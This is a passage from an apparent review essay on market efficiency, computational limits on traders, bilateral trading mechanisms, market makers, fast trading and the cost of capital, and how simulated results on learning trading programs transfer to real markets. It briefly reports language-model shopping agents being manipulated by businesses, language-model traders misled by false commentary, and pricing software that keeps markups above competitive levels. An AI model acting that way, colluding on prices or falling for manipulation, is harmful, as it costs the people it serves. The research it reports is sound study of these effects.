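The order of the three periods fits the theory, but so few periods would also fit many other theories, and the first includes the Great Depression. Momentum is also a poor example of a pattern that is hard to compute, since one formula with a six-month lookback describes it. Maymin offers the figures only as an illustration and notes that computing improved over the same years.

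Maymin also argues the converse, that an efficient market could solve NP-complete problems. One such problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in another list holds. Maymin represents each variable as a share, where buying it means true and selling it means false. The condition "a or b or not c" becomes an order to buy A, buy B or sell C, where filling any one part cancels the rest. If some way of filling all the orders is profitable, he says, an efficient market should find it.

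Exchanges do not offer such orders across different shares. The orders also allow traders to sell the investor share B under one condition and buy it from him under another, which would make b both true and false. The larger problem is that weak-form efficiency means traders cannot profit from using past prices, which is a much weaker requirement than solving any puzzle that somebody submits.

### Efficient for whom?

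In *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (2018, first circulated in 2009), Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola define a market as efficient with respect to given resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. They study memory, measured by how many past price moves a strategy can use.

*A New Kind of Finance* (Maymin, 2012) describes a price series in which a trader who remembers the last 22 moves can predict every tick. The price falls if the moves 21 and 22 ticks ago went in the same direction and rises if they differed, and the series takes more than four million ticks to repeat. To a trader who remembers only 21 moves, the next tick looks like a coin toss, because one of the two moves that determine it is missing. Hasanhodzic and colleagues prove that for every length of memory, some market is efficient for traders with that memory but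 not for those who remember one move more.

In their model, trading on a correct guess about the direction of a move shrinks the move by 1, and trading on a wrong guess enlarges it by 1. Suppose that a share's daily moves repeat every week as −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +2. Three times a week, a fall of 1 is followed by a rise of 1. The next move is a fall twice and the rise of 2 once, so a trader with a two-day memory bets on a fall each time. She is right on six days out of seven, and those moves shrink to zero, but the rise of 2 grows to 3. The researchers call such growing moves bubbles. In one of their simulations, a random pattern of 20 moves developed a bubble after 16 rounds of trading with a three-day memory.

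A trader with a short memory can also create a profit for one with a longer memory. The following cycle simplifies the one in the proof. Traders see recent moves but do not know which day of the cycle it is.

| Day | Size of move | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Random |
| 2 | 30 | Same as day 1 |
| 3 | 40 | Random |
| 4 | 1 | Up if days 2 and 3 went the same way, otherwise down |
| 5 | 1 | Random |
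| 6 | 20 | Random |
| 7 | 30 | Up if days 5 and 6 went the same way, otherwise down |
| 8 | 40 | Random |
| 9 | 1 | Down if days 7 and 8 went the same way, otherwise up |

A trader with a one-day memory can predict only day 2, because a move of 10 always comes before it. A two-day memory lets him predict day 7 as well. He still cannot predict days 4 and 9, because a move of 30 and then one of 40 come before both, and the rules for the two days are opposites.

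If the trader with the one-day memory goes first, she bets correctly on day 2 and shrinks that day's move from 30 to 29. The trader with the two-day memory can then tell day 4 from day 9, because moves of 29 and then 40 come before day 4, while moves of 30 and then 40 come before day 9. He predicts four days in each cycle instead of two. If another trader with a two-day memory had gone first, both moves of 30 would have shrunk to 29, and days 4 and 9 would have remained unpredictable. The extra profit therefore exists only because the more limited trader changed one of those moves and not the other.

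Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the technological arms race among trading firms. The example proves that such profits are possible but provides little evidence of their size. It assumes that the cycle repeats exactly, every trade has the same effect on the price, and traders act in turn. The researchers defend the last assumption by noting that some popular strategies update only once a month, which leaves faster traders time to exploit them.

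### An order book that computes

Weinberger grades markets by the kind of machine that could profit from them. The weakest kind is the finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states however long its input. No finite-state machine can profit by betting on the digits of 123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, because in the long run every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. But an ordinary program that can count can predict every digit.

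Weinberger thinks that real markets sometimes fail to meet even the lowest grade of efficiency, because simple rules such as trend following still make money. But these opportunities close faster than they used to. When he joined the bank HSBC in 1992, a trader there worked full time on gaps between three exchange rates, such as a difference between buying a currency directly and buying it by way of a third currency. Within months the bank had to reassign the trader, because its systems were too slow to exploit the gaps regularly. Weinberger also cites the Medallion Fund, which earned an average of 39.9 percent a year after fees from 1989 to 2022, as a sign that the same market information is more available to some investors than to others. The record of one famous fund can't show how much of its returns came from computing power.

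Weinberger's main objection to Maymin is that a trader profits only by closing a position, which depends on the orders in the book at that time. Predicting what the book will do can be harder than any problem in NP. He proves that if traders can make an order depend on whether an earlier one was filled at a given price, then deciding whether a particular order will ever be filled is PSPACE-complete.

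The proof turns order books into a computer. The number of units for sale in each security at a set price works as a counter:

- A new sell order adds 1 to the counter.
- A buy order subtracts 1. The program also places a spare unit for sale one tick higher, so if the counter was already at zero, the buy order fills at the higher price.
- The price at which the order filled determines which order comes next, just as a test determines a program's next instruction.

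Chains of such orders can carry out any computation. If orders could be of any size, no method could always tell whether a given order would be filled. Limits on size make the question answerable in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete. Most exchanges do not accept these conditional orders, but brokers' order-routing systems do.

This is again a worst-case result, since the hard examples are chains of orders designed to act as a program. It also assumes that the trader knows every order, including hidden ones. Predicting whether the price will probably rise in the next minute is easier than predicting exactly which orders will be filled.

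Weinberger and Maymin also disagree about whether a market is efficient when its prices contain a pattern that takes too long to find. Maymin calls it inefficient, while Weinberger calls it efficient for everyone who lacks the resources to compute the pattern, since they can earn nothing from it. Weinberger's usage fits the definition of informational efficiency better, though it allows a price to be efficient for every trader and still be far from fundamental value.

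### Prices that no fast trader can exploit without limit

Limits on traders' computation also make it easier to set prices that they cannot exploit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a prediction market in which each share pays 1 dollar if a mathematical claim is true, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digit is already fixed, but a trader who has not calculated it has to treat it as uncertain.

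*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires prices to be such that no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks a limited amount can earn unlimited profits over time. This makes prices informative, because if they never came to reflect a pattern that some fast method can detect, a trader could use that method to exploit them forever. If no fast method predicts the distant digits of π, for example, the price of a contract that pays $1 if a given digit is 7 has to approach 10 cents.

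Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. It works out what the traders would do at each possible price and picks one at which they can gain almost nothing. With a single share, and a combined order that changes smoothly with the price, the reasoning is simple:

- If the traders would sell at a price of 0, or buy at a price of 1, they cannot gain at that price.
- Otherwise they buy at 0 and sell at 1, so at some price in between their orders cancel out.

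The program takes more and more strategies into account as the days pass, so it eventually covers every polynomial-time one.

So limits on computing do not rule out prices that no fast trader can exploit. But the program that sets them needs a great deal of computing power, because it has to simulate all the traders it faces. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical and inefficient in its use of resources. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so a price may be badly wrong on any particular day. In a real market, moreover, the traders set the prices, rather than a program with more computing power than all of them.

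### Good allocations without computing the prices

Computation may also limit how well markets distribute goods. In a general equilibrium, each good has a single price, and supply equals demand for all goods at once. In the textbook account, which goes back to Léon Walras, an auctioneer adjusts the prices until supply equals demand for every good and only then lets people trade. Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, argues that the general methods for computing such prices take more than polynomial time, and that the auctioneer is therefore an implausible model of real markets.

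This is a worst-case argument too, and equilibrium is easier to find in some economies. *Graphical Economics* describes consumers who trade only with their neighbours in a network, and gives a method that finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of consumers if the network has no loops. Rockafellar (2023) writes that price adjustment generally converges when people already hold amounts not too far from equilibrium.

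Axtell's alternative has no auctioneer, and people trade directly whenever a deal benefits both sides. In an earlier version of *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (1999) proved that such two-person trading reaches a Pareto-efficient allocation in polynomial time. The number of deals is proportional to AN², where A is the number of people and N the number of goods. The number of deals per person therefore doesn't grow with the population, and many pairs can trade at the same time. Doubling the number of goods quadruples the number of deals.

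The result usually differs from the textbook equilibrium. In the earlier example, the buyers valued a good at 10 and 8, and the sellers' costs were 2 and 4. At a single price of 6, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 gain 4 each, and the other two gain 2 each. If instead the buyer at 10 pays 9 to the seller at 4, and the buyer at 8 pays 3 to the seller at 2, the total gain is still 12, so the allocation is fully efficient. But the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 now gain only 1 each, and both would have done better by trading with each other.

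An allocation is outside the core when some group could have done better by trading only among its own members. Axtell (2005) lists such allocations as a feature of decentralised exchange, along with different prices for the same good and changes in the distribution of wealth. Equilibrium is therefore a much more demanding condition than efficiency, and the difficulty of computing an equilibrium does not show that markets waste gains from trade.

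Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell's result assumes a high level of information within the groups that bargain. Each group has to find a deal that leaves its members no further gains from trade, which is hard if they conceal what the goods are worth to them. The random traders of Gode, Spear and Sunder needed less information, since each knew only its own preferences, but they traded only two goods.

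Trading in pairs can also miss exchanges that would help everyone involved. Suppose Ann has apples and wants bread, Ben has bread and wants cheese, and Cleo has cheese and wants apples. A three-way swap would help them all, but no two of them can make a deal. *Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange* credits papers by Allan Feldman in 1973 and Trout Rader in 1976 with working out when two-person trade reaches a Pareto-efficient allocation. Feldman's condition is that everyone holds some of one good that everyone values. Money usually serves as that good, so Ann can buy bread from Ben and sell her apples to Cleo.

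## Whether accurate prices lead to good allocations

Axtell's pairs of traders can get goods to the people who value them most while paying different prices for the same good. Conversely, a share price can be exactly right without making anybody better off. Researchers who judge a market by the accuracy of its prices may therefore disagree with those who judge it by how it allocates goods, even if both measure correctly.

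By itself, a wrong price only transfers money from one side of a trade to the other. It causes waste when it leads the wrong people to trade or companies to invest in the wrong things.

### The best that voluntary trade can do

Traders who look after their own interests generally can't realise every possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them and knows only how likely the other's possible values are. They may haggle, exchange sealed offers or follow any other rule that meets three conditions:

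- Either side can refuse to take part, so nobody takes part expecting to lose.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.
- Each side reveals its true value only if that is in its interest.

If the two ranges of values overlap and every value in them is possible, no such rule produces a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. An official can get honest figures from both by letting them trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher, charging the buyer the seller's figure and paying the seller the buyer's figure. Neither can then get a better price by lying. If the cost is 40 and the value is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60 and the official supplies the other 20. The official pays an average of 16.7 per meeting,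 which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller average subsidy would let every worthwhile trade happen.

Without a subsidy, both sides hold out for a better price. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a game in which the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium the seller asks for 25 plus two-thirds of his cost, and the buyer offers 8.3 plus two-thirds of her value. If his cost is 40 and her value is 60, he asks for 51.7 and she offers 48.3, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 20. They trade only when her value exceeds his cost by at least 25. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary, self-financing rule realises a larger total gain in this case. This game's rule realises 27/32 of the possible gain, or 84 percent. The failed trades are those with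 the smallest gains, so the rule loses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 percent of the gain.

The table compares this with some other ways for the same two people to trade.

| How they trade | When they trade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest figures and an outside subsidy | The value exceeds the cost | 100% |
| The best rule without a subsidy | The value exceeds the cost by at least 25 | 84% |
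| A fixed price of 50 | The cost is below 50 and the value above it | 75% |
| Through a broker who maximises his own profit | The value exceeds the cost by at least 50 | 50% |
| One random offer each, with no offer at a loss | The buyer's offer is at least the seller's | 23% |

With a fixed price, nobody needs a strategy, and the result is fairly close to that of the best rule. The broker, who resembles a market maker without rivals, halves the gain that the buyer and seller could have had and keeps half of what is left.

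The random traders in the last row get only one try. If they could keep drawing new offers, they would eventually agree on every worthwhile trade and beat the best that clever traders can do, because they never hold out for a better price. The limit of 84 percent therefore comes from self-interest, and a trading program that falls short of 100 percent in a deal between two parties may not be making a mistake.

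The figure does not apply to large markets. When there are many buyers and sellers, each has little influence on the price and little reason to hold out for a better one, so the unavoidable loss shrinks. The figure therefore doesn't conflict with the near-complete efficiency of Gode and Sunder's markets, which had twelve traders. It is a fair standard for a rarely traded bond or a one-off contract, but far too lenient for a busy stock exchange.

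Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result also depends on its assumptions. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves every gain from trade. Their proof also assumes that each person's utility is their value for the object plus their money. Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and find that fully efficient trade is usually possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to private information. Figueroa (2026) shows in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* that, with several assets, the cost of getting everyone to take part depends on who owns what and on whether the assets are substitutes or complements.

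### When a market maker helps the other traders

People who want to trade also arrive at different times, so they often trade with the wrong partner. *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah, Wright and Wellman, 2017) explains how a market maker can prevent this. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 10 and 5, two sellers have costs of 7 and 2, and all of them post honest offers. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. But if the buyer at 10 and the seller at 7 arrive first, they trade with each other, and so do the remaining two, for a total gain of 6. Only 8 of the 24 possible orders of arrival lead to the best outcome.

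A market maker who bids 5.50 and asks 6.50 throughout always produces the efficient outcome. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 trade with the market maker no matter when they arrive, and the other two traders stay out. The market maker earns 1 and the traders share 7, compared with an average of 6.67 without a market maker. Quotes of 5 and 7 produce the same efficient outcome, but the traders then share only 6, less than they would average without a market maker.

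Here accurate quotes do improve the allocation. If the market maker quoted 8 and 9, both sellers would sell to it, and it would be left with a unit that cost its seller 7 but is worth only 5 to the remaining buyer. The total gain would be back to 6.

Wah and colleagues then simulated a more realistic market for a security. Its fundamental value changes over time and is the same for everyone, but each trader also places a private value on holding more or less of it. When two people trade, their joint gain is the difference between their private values, because the price and the fundamental value cancel out. Traders arrive at random times to buy or sell one unit and have limited time to trade. They use variants of the zero-intelligence strategy, and the researchers searched for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching.

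One study compared markets with and without a market maker in 30 settings. A single market maker always made a profit, and it raised the total gain in all but four comparisons. Its profit sometimes exceeded the increase, which left the other traders worse off. Those traders were more likely to benefit in markets with few traders and when they had few chances to trade. With two or four market makers, spreads were narrower, and the other traders did better in every setting than with one market maker or none.

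Two market makers were enough here because they chose strategies from a limited list that were stable against each other. With the same number of rivals, the self-taught programs of Colliard and colleagues settled on prices well above the competitive level, so they would probably keep more of the gain. Wah and colleagues also point out that a market maker adds nothing if traders can return to the market as often as they like at no cost, since they will then trade among themselves until no gains are left.

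### Language models that buy services

Every share of a company is alike, but someone who buys a service has to find out who offers what. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, used a simulated market to test whether language models can do this for people. Some models acted for customers and others for competing businesses such as restaurants. A customer's model searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers knew what every customer wanted and what every business offered, so they could calculate the best possible outcome.

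The most capable models came close to the best possible allocation when the search returned the right businesses. Their results fell sharply as the market grew and they had more options to consider. All of the models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Simon's house seller did the same because her offers expired, but a program that can collect several proposals before it pays has no such reason and gives up gains by accepting the first. Businesses that dealt with such customers would have good reason to spend money on speed, much as high-frequency traders do.

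InfoQ's *AI Agents Fail Manipulation Tests in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace Simulation* (2025) reports that models failed tests in which some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' programs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still shows that customers can end up with the wrong supplier when offers are fairly priced, because a customer's program may never compare the offers.

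### Learning a fact early and learning something new

Whether accurate share prices improve what companies produce depends on the kind of information in the prices. Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will learn anyway, from discovery, which is finding out something that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Suppose one farmer's field yields 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and her neighbour's field does the reverse. Both kinds of year are equally likely. Before the season they agree to share the harvest equally, so each is certain of 50 sacks. If somebody announces the weather before they agree, the farmer whose field will do well no longer wants to share. The total harvest is still 100 sacks, but before the announcement each farmer faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, a risk both would pay to avoid. Hirshleifer concluded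 that in such a case a community should jointly pay nothing to learn the future.

A single farmer who secretly learned what the weather would be could profit by trading with people who did not know. Hirshleifer argued that this private gain gives people a reason to gather information even when it has no use to society. Economists had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that inventors cannot capture the full value of their discoveries and so invent too little.

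The forecast becomes valuable once it can change what people produce. If the farmers learn the weather before planting and can choose their crops, both plant the crop that suits the weather, and the harvest rises from 100 sacks to 200.

Fast trading programs mostly bring information into prices only seconds before it would have become known anyway. In the latency arbitrage example, the price reached 100.10 whoever won the race. *The speed premium* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist John Cochrane, who doubts that companies need price discovery every millisecond to guide their investment.

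Much of the research that slower investors do also produces foreknowledge. A company's managers usually know its earnings before they announce them, so an investor who works them out two weeks early tells the managers nothing new. Weller's jump ratio and the related measures of Lee and Watts therefore can't show by themselves that reduced research harms production. They show harm only if the investors who stop forecasting earnings would also have found things the managers did not know, such as the size of the market for a new product.

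### What managers learn from prices

One way to look for such discoveries is to see whether companies act on their own share prices. *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-To-Price Sensitivity* (Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev, 2022) studies how strongly a company's investment responds to its share price. If managers learn from the market, they should invest more after the price rises and less after it falls, and the response should be stronger when the price contains more information that is new to them.

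Aliyev and colleagues found that the response was stronger in companies with more algorithmic trading, and that these companies later performed better. They concluded that algorithms on the whole encourage investors to produce new information. The published version, *The good and evil of algos* (2025), reports that algorithms that supply liquidity by posting quotes strengthened managers' ability to learn from prices, while those that take liquidity by trading against others' quotes weakened it. Operating performance rose with the first kind and fell with the second.

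This fits the earlier arguments that wide spreads and order detection make research less profitable. It also suggests that a single figure for "algorithmic trading" combines two opposite effects, which may be one reason studies disagree about whether algorithmic trading reduces research.

The measure is imperfect because investment can follow the share price even if managers learn nothing from it. A company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply by selling new ones, and good news about an industry can raise both its share prices and its investment. The better performance is some evidence that managers do learn from prices, because cheap money alone would give companies less reason to choose better projects.

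### Fast trading and the cost of capital

Share prices also affect production through the return that investors require. A company whose shareholders expect 12 percent a year should reject a project that would earn 10. Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues tested whether high-frequency trading changes this cost of equity capital. They estimated it in each quarter with the standard formula

r = r_f + β · (expected market return − r_f)

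where r_f is the return on a safe investment. Beta (β) is the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1 percent. The theory rewards investors only for this shared risk, because they can avoid the rest by holding many different shares. The researchers also used a three-factor version, which adds rewards for holding small companies and companies that are cheap relative to their accounts.

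The Nasdaq exchange began letting firms place their computers next to its own in 2005, and it sped up its handling of orders and data in 2010. The researchers matched companies listed on Nasdaq with similar companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange by industry, size, profits, debt, cash and other characteristics. This gave almost 690 pairs for 2005 and 660 for 2010. They compared the two groups from four quarters before each upgrade to four quarters after it.

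The table shows how much Nasdaq companies' cost of equity changed relative to that of their New York counterparts, in percentage points per quarter. The average cost of equity was about 3.5 percent a quarter.

| Companies | 2005, standard formula | 2005, three factors | 2010, standard formula | 2010, three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Beta below 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
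| Beta of 1 or more | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Most liquid 30 percent | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

For all companies together, three of the four estimates are statistically significant, and they amount to increases of 4 to 8 percent. The increase comes entirely from shares with low betas. Their betas rose by 24 percent after the first upgrade and 17 percent after the second, and the cost of capital rose more for those that were harder to trade. Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues attribute this to fast programs, which watch thousands of shares and trade them on the same market-wide signals, so shares that used to move independently of the market begin to follow it.

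The researchers also conclude that fast trading lowers the cost of capital for the most liquid shares, where it makes trading cheaper. Its effect was clearly better for those shares than for others, but the net changes in the last row, each the sum of two of the paper's estimates, are close to zero.

They repeated the test in Hong Kong, whose exchange introduced a faster system in 2014, comparing 378 companies there with 378 matched companies from Shanghai. The cost of capital rose by 0.79 points a quarter overall and by 1.73 for low-beta shares. For the most liquid shares, the estimates imply a smaller increase rather than a fall. Shanghai is a doubtful comparison because share prices there more than doubled in the year to June 2015, during the test period.

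More basically, the higher betas may not reflect higher risk. If the market rises by 1 percent, a little-traded share might rise by 0.6 percent the same day and by another 0.3 percent the next day, when traders catch up. A beta calculated from daily returns, as in this study, is then 0.6. If fast programs bring the whole reaction into the first day, the beta becomes 0.9. With a safe return of 1 percent a quarter and a market reward of 2 points, the formula's cost of capital rises from 2.2 to 2.8 percent, although the company is no riskier and only its price has become more accurate. The increase was largest among shares that were hard to trade, as one would expect if this happened.

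An October 2026 revision of the paper adds evidence on investment that makes this explanation less likely to be complete. After the 2010 upgrade, low-beta companies cut their investment, and the most liquid companies invested relatively more. A change in measurement alone would not reduce investment unless managers used the same formula to choose projects, as many do. In that case, quicker prices would have led companies to turn down worthwhile projects.

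### Evidence that would decide the matter

The doubt about betas is the easiest to resolve. A one-day delay hardly affects monthly returns, so researchers could recalculate the betas around the Nasdaq upgrades from monthly data. If the monthly betas also rose, the shares did become riskier to hold. As a further check, researchers could look at the prices at which the companies sold new shares, which show the cost of capital without relying on a formula.

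The American experiment with price steps could show whether more informative prices improve investment, because the wider step made prices more informative, though it also made trading more expensive. Researchers could compare what the two groups of companies invested during the experiment and what those investments earned afterwards. The group with the wider step should have chosen more profitable projects if informative prices guide managers, and invested less if the cost of trading matters more. The experiment lasted two years, which is a short time for either effect to appear, and the companies were small.

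A laboratory market could measure accuracy and allocation together. Traders would receive clues about which of two projects is better, and a manager without clues would see only the share price before choosing one. The experimenter would know the right choice and could run the same market with human market makers, fast programs or language models. Accuracy would be a good guide to allocation if the manager's choices improved whenever prices came closer to value, but not if they improved only when prices contained information the manager lacked.

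Such an experiment should include cases where the price affects the value it measures. Suppose a company is worth 100, or 80 if its factory has a hidden fault, and the manager can repair the fault at no cost once she knows of it. If traders know of the fault, expect a repair and pay 100, she learns nothing from the price, makes no repair, and the company is worth 80. If they pay 80, she learns of the fault and repairs it, and the company is worth 100. Neither price matches the resulting value, however well informed the traders are.

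## Whether results from simulated markets hold in real ones

Studies of fast trading use records from real exchanges, but most of what economists know about self-taught market-making programs and language-model traders comes from simulated markets. Those findings apply to real prices only if trading firms run similar programs and the simulations left out nothing that would have changed the result.

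### What trading firms run

Surveys show that AI is common in finance but not what it does there. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of firms used it, up from 58 percent in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17 percent of the uses. These figures cover the whole industry, and the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists fraud detection and customer support among the benefits, so a firm can count as a user without trading at all. The 2026 survey also covers agentic AI, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own. The lawyer Whittaker (2026) expected its results by the end of the year.

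Market makers still use fixed rules for the quickest decisions, and slower programs can add a forecast. In supervised learning, a program learns from past examples with known answers, such as the state of the order book at one moment and the price ten seconds later. If it then predicts a rise of 0.4 cents, a fixed rule can raise both the firm's quotes by 0.4 cents. The London market maker XTX Markets says it uses machine learning to forecast the prices of tens of thousands of instruments and trades on the forecasts.

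According to the law firm Ashurst, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in 2024 that many firms seemed to use machine learning mostly in this supervised way and not with neural networks. Such a program doesn't find its own quotes by trial and error, so the simulated markups are weak evidence of how it would behave.

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, is used for narrower trading tasks. JPMorgan introduced LOXM in 2017 and Royal Bank of Canada introduced Aiden in 2020, both to carry out clients' large orders cheaply. Nasdaq uses reinforcement learning within the exchange, for an order type that trades at the midpoint between bid and ask. These orders wait a few milliseconds before trading, which protects their owners from fast traders who know that the price is about to move. In 2023 the SEC approved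 a version in which a learning program sets the wait for each stock and revises it every 30 seconds. Longer waits give more protection but result in fewer trades. In Nasdaq's own tests, the program raised the number of completed orders by about 20 percent and cut losses from later price moves by about 11 percent. But it chooses waiting times from a narrow range and has no rival to learn against, so it could hardly learn to charge a markup.

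Programs that decide for themselves what to trade seem to be rare. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers that AI was "reshaping finance at speed". According to a news report on the website of the exchange operator Euronext, she also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly. The same report cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used agentic AI, but that figure covers far more than trading.

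In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, human traders told St. Clair (2026) that the risk of a rogue agent and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in believing this.

| Kind of program | Typical job | Main evidence on how it affects prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Posting, cancelling and sniping quotes | Exchange records |
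| Supervised forecasts | Predicting the next price move | Exchange records, which don't separate them from fixed rules |
| Reinforcement learning | Carrying out large orders, timing them | Simulations of a different job, setting quotes or trading on private information |
| Language models | Reading news and reports, operational tasks | Experiments, and trading during ChatGPT outages |

### Training on past data

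The simulated market makers of Colliard and colleagues learned while trading, and they learned about only one price from each client. A firm on a public exchange can learn much faster because exchanges publish trades. A client who buys at 5 would also have bought at 4.90, so a program can use the published trades to calculate what a lower quote would have earned without posting it.

This removes much of the noise that stopped the simulated programs from undercutting. At a price of 3, those programs had far too few tries to learn that undercutting was profitable. Even there, a program that learned about the lower price from all million clients would measure a gain of about 17 standard errors.

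Historical data can't show how rivals would have responded to an undercut. A program trained on such data therefore tends to treat an undercut as winning clients for good, much as the simulated program whose rival always charged 5 did. Programs trained separately on old data should thus undercut one another more than programs that learned together.

Two things could weaken this conclusion. Firms retrain their programs on new data that include the responses of other firms' programs, so over many rounds they may slowly repeat the process seen in the simulations. In many bond and currency markets, clients ask a few dealers for private quotes, and a dealer who loses the trade often learns little else, which puts it in nearly the same position as the simulated programs. If learning programs keep spreads wide anywhere, they are more likely to do so in these markets than on a stock exchange.

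### Human oversight

People can overrule a program whose quotes look wrong or tell it to stop a price war. Human dealers have also kept spreads wide without software. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded shares when prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 70 of them, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. When newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares abruptly started to use them.

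Oversight should work better against the mistakes of language models. The traders that Ross and colleagues fed false commentary could not check it against another source, whereas a person at a trading desk could telephone the company. But if a supervisor needs five minutes to check a claim, that is soon enough to stop a program that trades daily and too late for one that trades every second.

### Rivals who enter

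Most of the simulations fix the number of learning programs. In a real market a wide spread attracts new firms, though entry need not remove the markup. Suppose clients trade nothing if the markup over market makers' costs is 12 cents, and one more share for each cent below that. In the standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to sell, N firms settle on a markup of

12 / (N + 1) cents

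With five firms the markup is 2 cents. Clients buy ten shares, so each firm sells two and earns 4 cents. With eleven firms the markup is 1 cent, and each firm sells one share and earns 1 cent. Entry therefore stops at five firms if staying in business costs 4 cents, and at eleven if it costs 1 cent.

The cost of entry therefore matters a good deal, and on fast exchanges it includes the equipment needed to avoid being sniped.

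### Conditions that change

The programs of Colliard and colleagues dealt with a million clients in a market that did not change. A share that trades 100,000 times a day reaches a million trades in two weeks, which is short enough for a comparison with the simulation to make sense, but one that trades 100 times a day takes 40 years.

Programs that learn only from live trading could never settle on stable quotes in most shares. Their prices may still be uncompetitive, because the simulated quotes started high and fell only as the programs learned. In a thinly traded share, a program may have learned little by the time conditions change, so its price depends mainly on how its programmers set it up. They would probably give it a model of the market, as Das did, rather than just a list of prices.

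### New market makers in Canada

*High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) provides the best evidence from a real stock market on how quickly competition narrows spreads. It studies Alpha, a new Canadian exchange that 11 high-frequency trading firms joined over four years. As more of these firms arrived, spreads on Alpha moved towards those on the older Toronto Stock Exchange, and slower traders paid less to trade.

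Colliard and colleagues' learning programs also narrowed their spreads gradually as their number grew, whereas Glosten and Milgrom's model and the simple model of latency arbitrage predict that adding firms beyond the second does not change spreads.

But other explanations fit equally well. Brogaard and Garriott favour the idea that fast firms compete in quantities, as in the example with the markup of 12/(N + 1), which requires no learning. Market makers who dislike risk would also narrow their spreads as more of them shared the inventory. And Alpha was new, so its spreads might have narrowed anyway as business grew, and that growth would also have attracted fast firms. The study is good evidence against the assumption that two rivals are enough, but it only weakly supports trial-and-error learning as the reason.

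The simulations also predict that quotes respond faster to a rise in risk than to a fall, and that quotes are higher when clients' private reasons for trading vary more. Testing these two predictions would better distinguish between the explanations.

American practice seems to contradict the second of these predictions. Brokers send most small investors' market orders to specialised trading firms, which usually fill them at slightly better prices than the exchanges' quotes. Glosten and Milgrom would expect this, because small investors tend to be less informed than other traders. But brokers also compare the firms' prices and can move their business, a pressure absent from the simulations.

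### Petrol stations in Germany

The closest field evidence that pricing software can raise markups comes from petrol stations in Germany, which have to report every price change to a public database. Software that sets prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day and quicker responses to rivals. Because stations choose whether to adopt, the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

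Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only at those with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In the first version of the paper, from 2020, the average increase was about 9 percent, and 28 percent where two rivals had both adopted it. The increase took about a year to appear.

Better forecasting of demand does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have helped stations without rivals too. The delay is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut, but station owners may also have needed a year to trust the software. The researchers could not see how the programs worked, or whether rivals had bought them from the same supplier.

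Share trading differs from selling petrol in ways that probably make markups harder to keep. Drivers don't know more than the station about what petrol is worth, so there is no adverse selection to obscure the profit from a lower price. A new station needs land and a permit, while a trading firm can start quoting another share the same day. Unlike a petrol station, a market maker who undercuts can win nearly all the trade in a share within milliseconds. The petrol study therefore makes simulated markups more believable in general, but not on busy exchanges.

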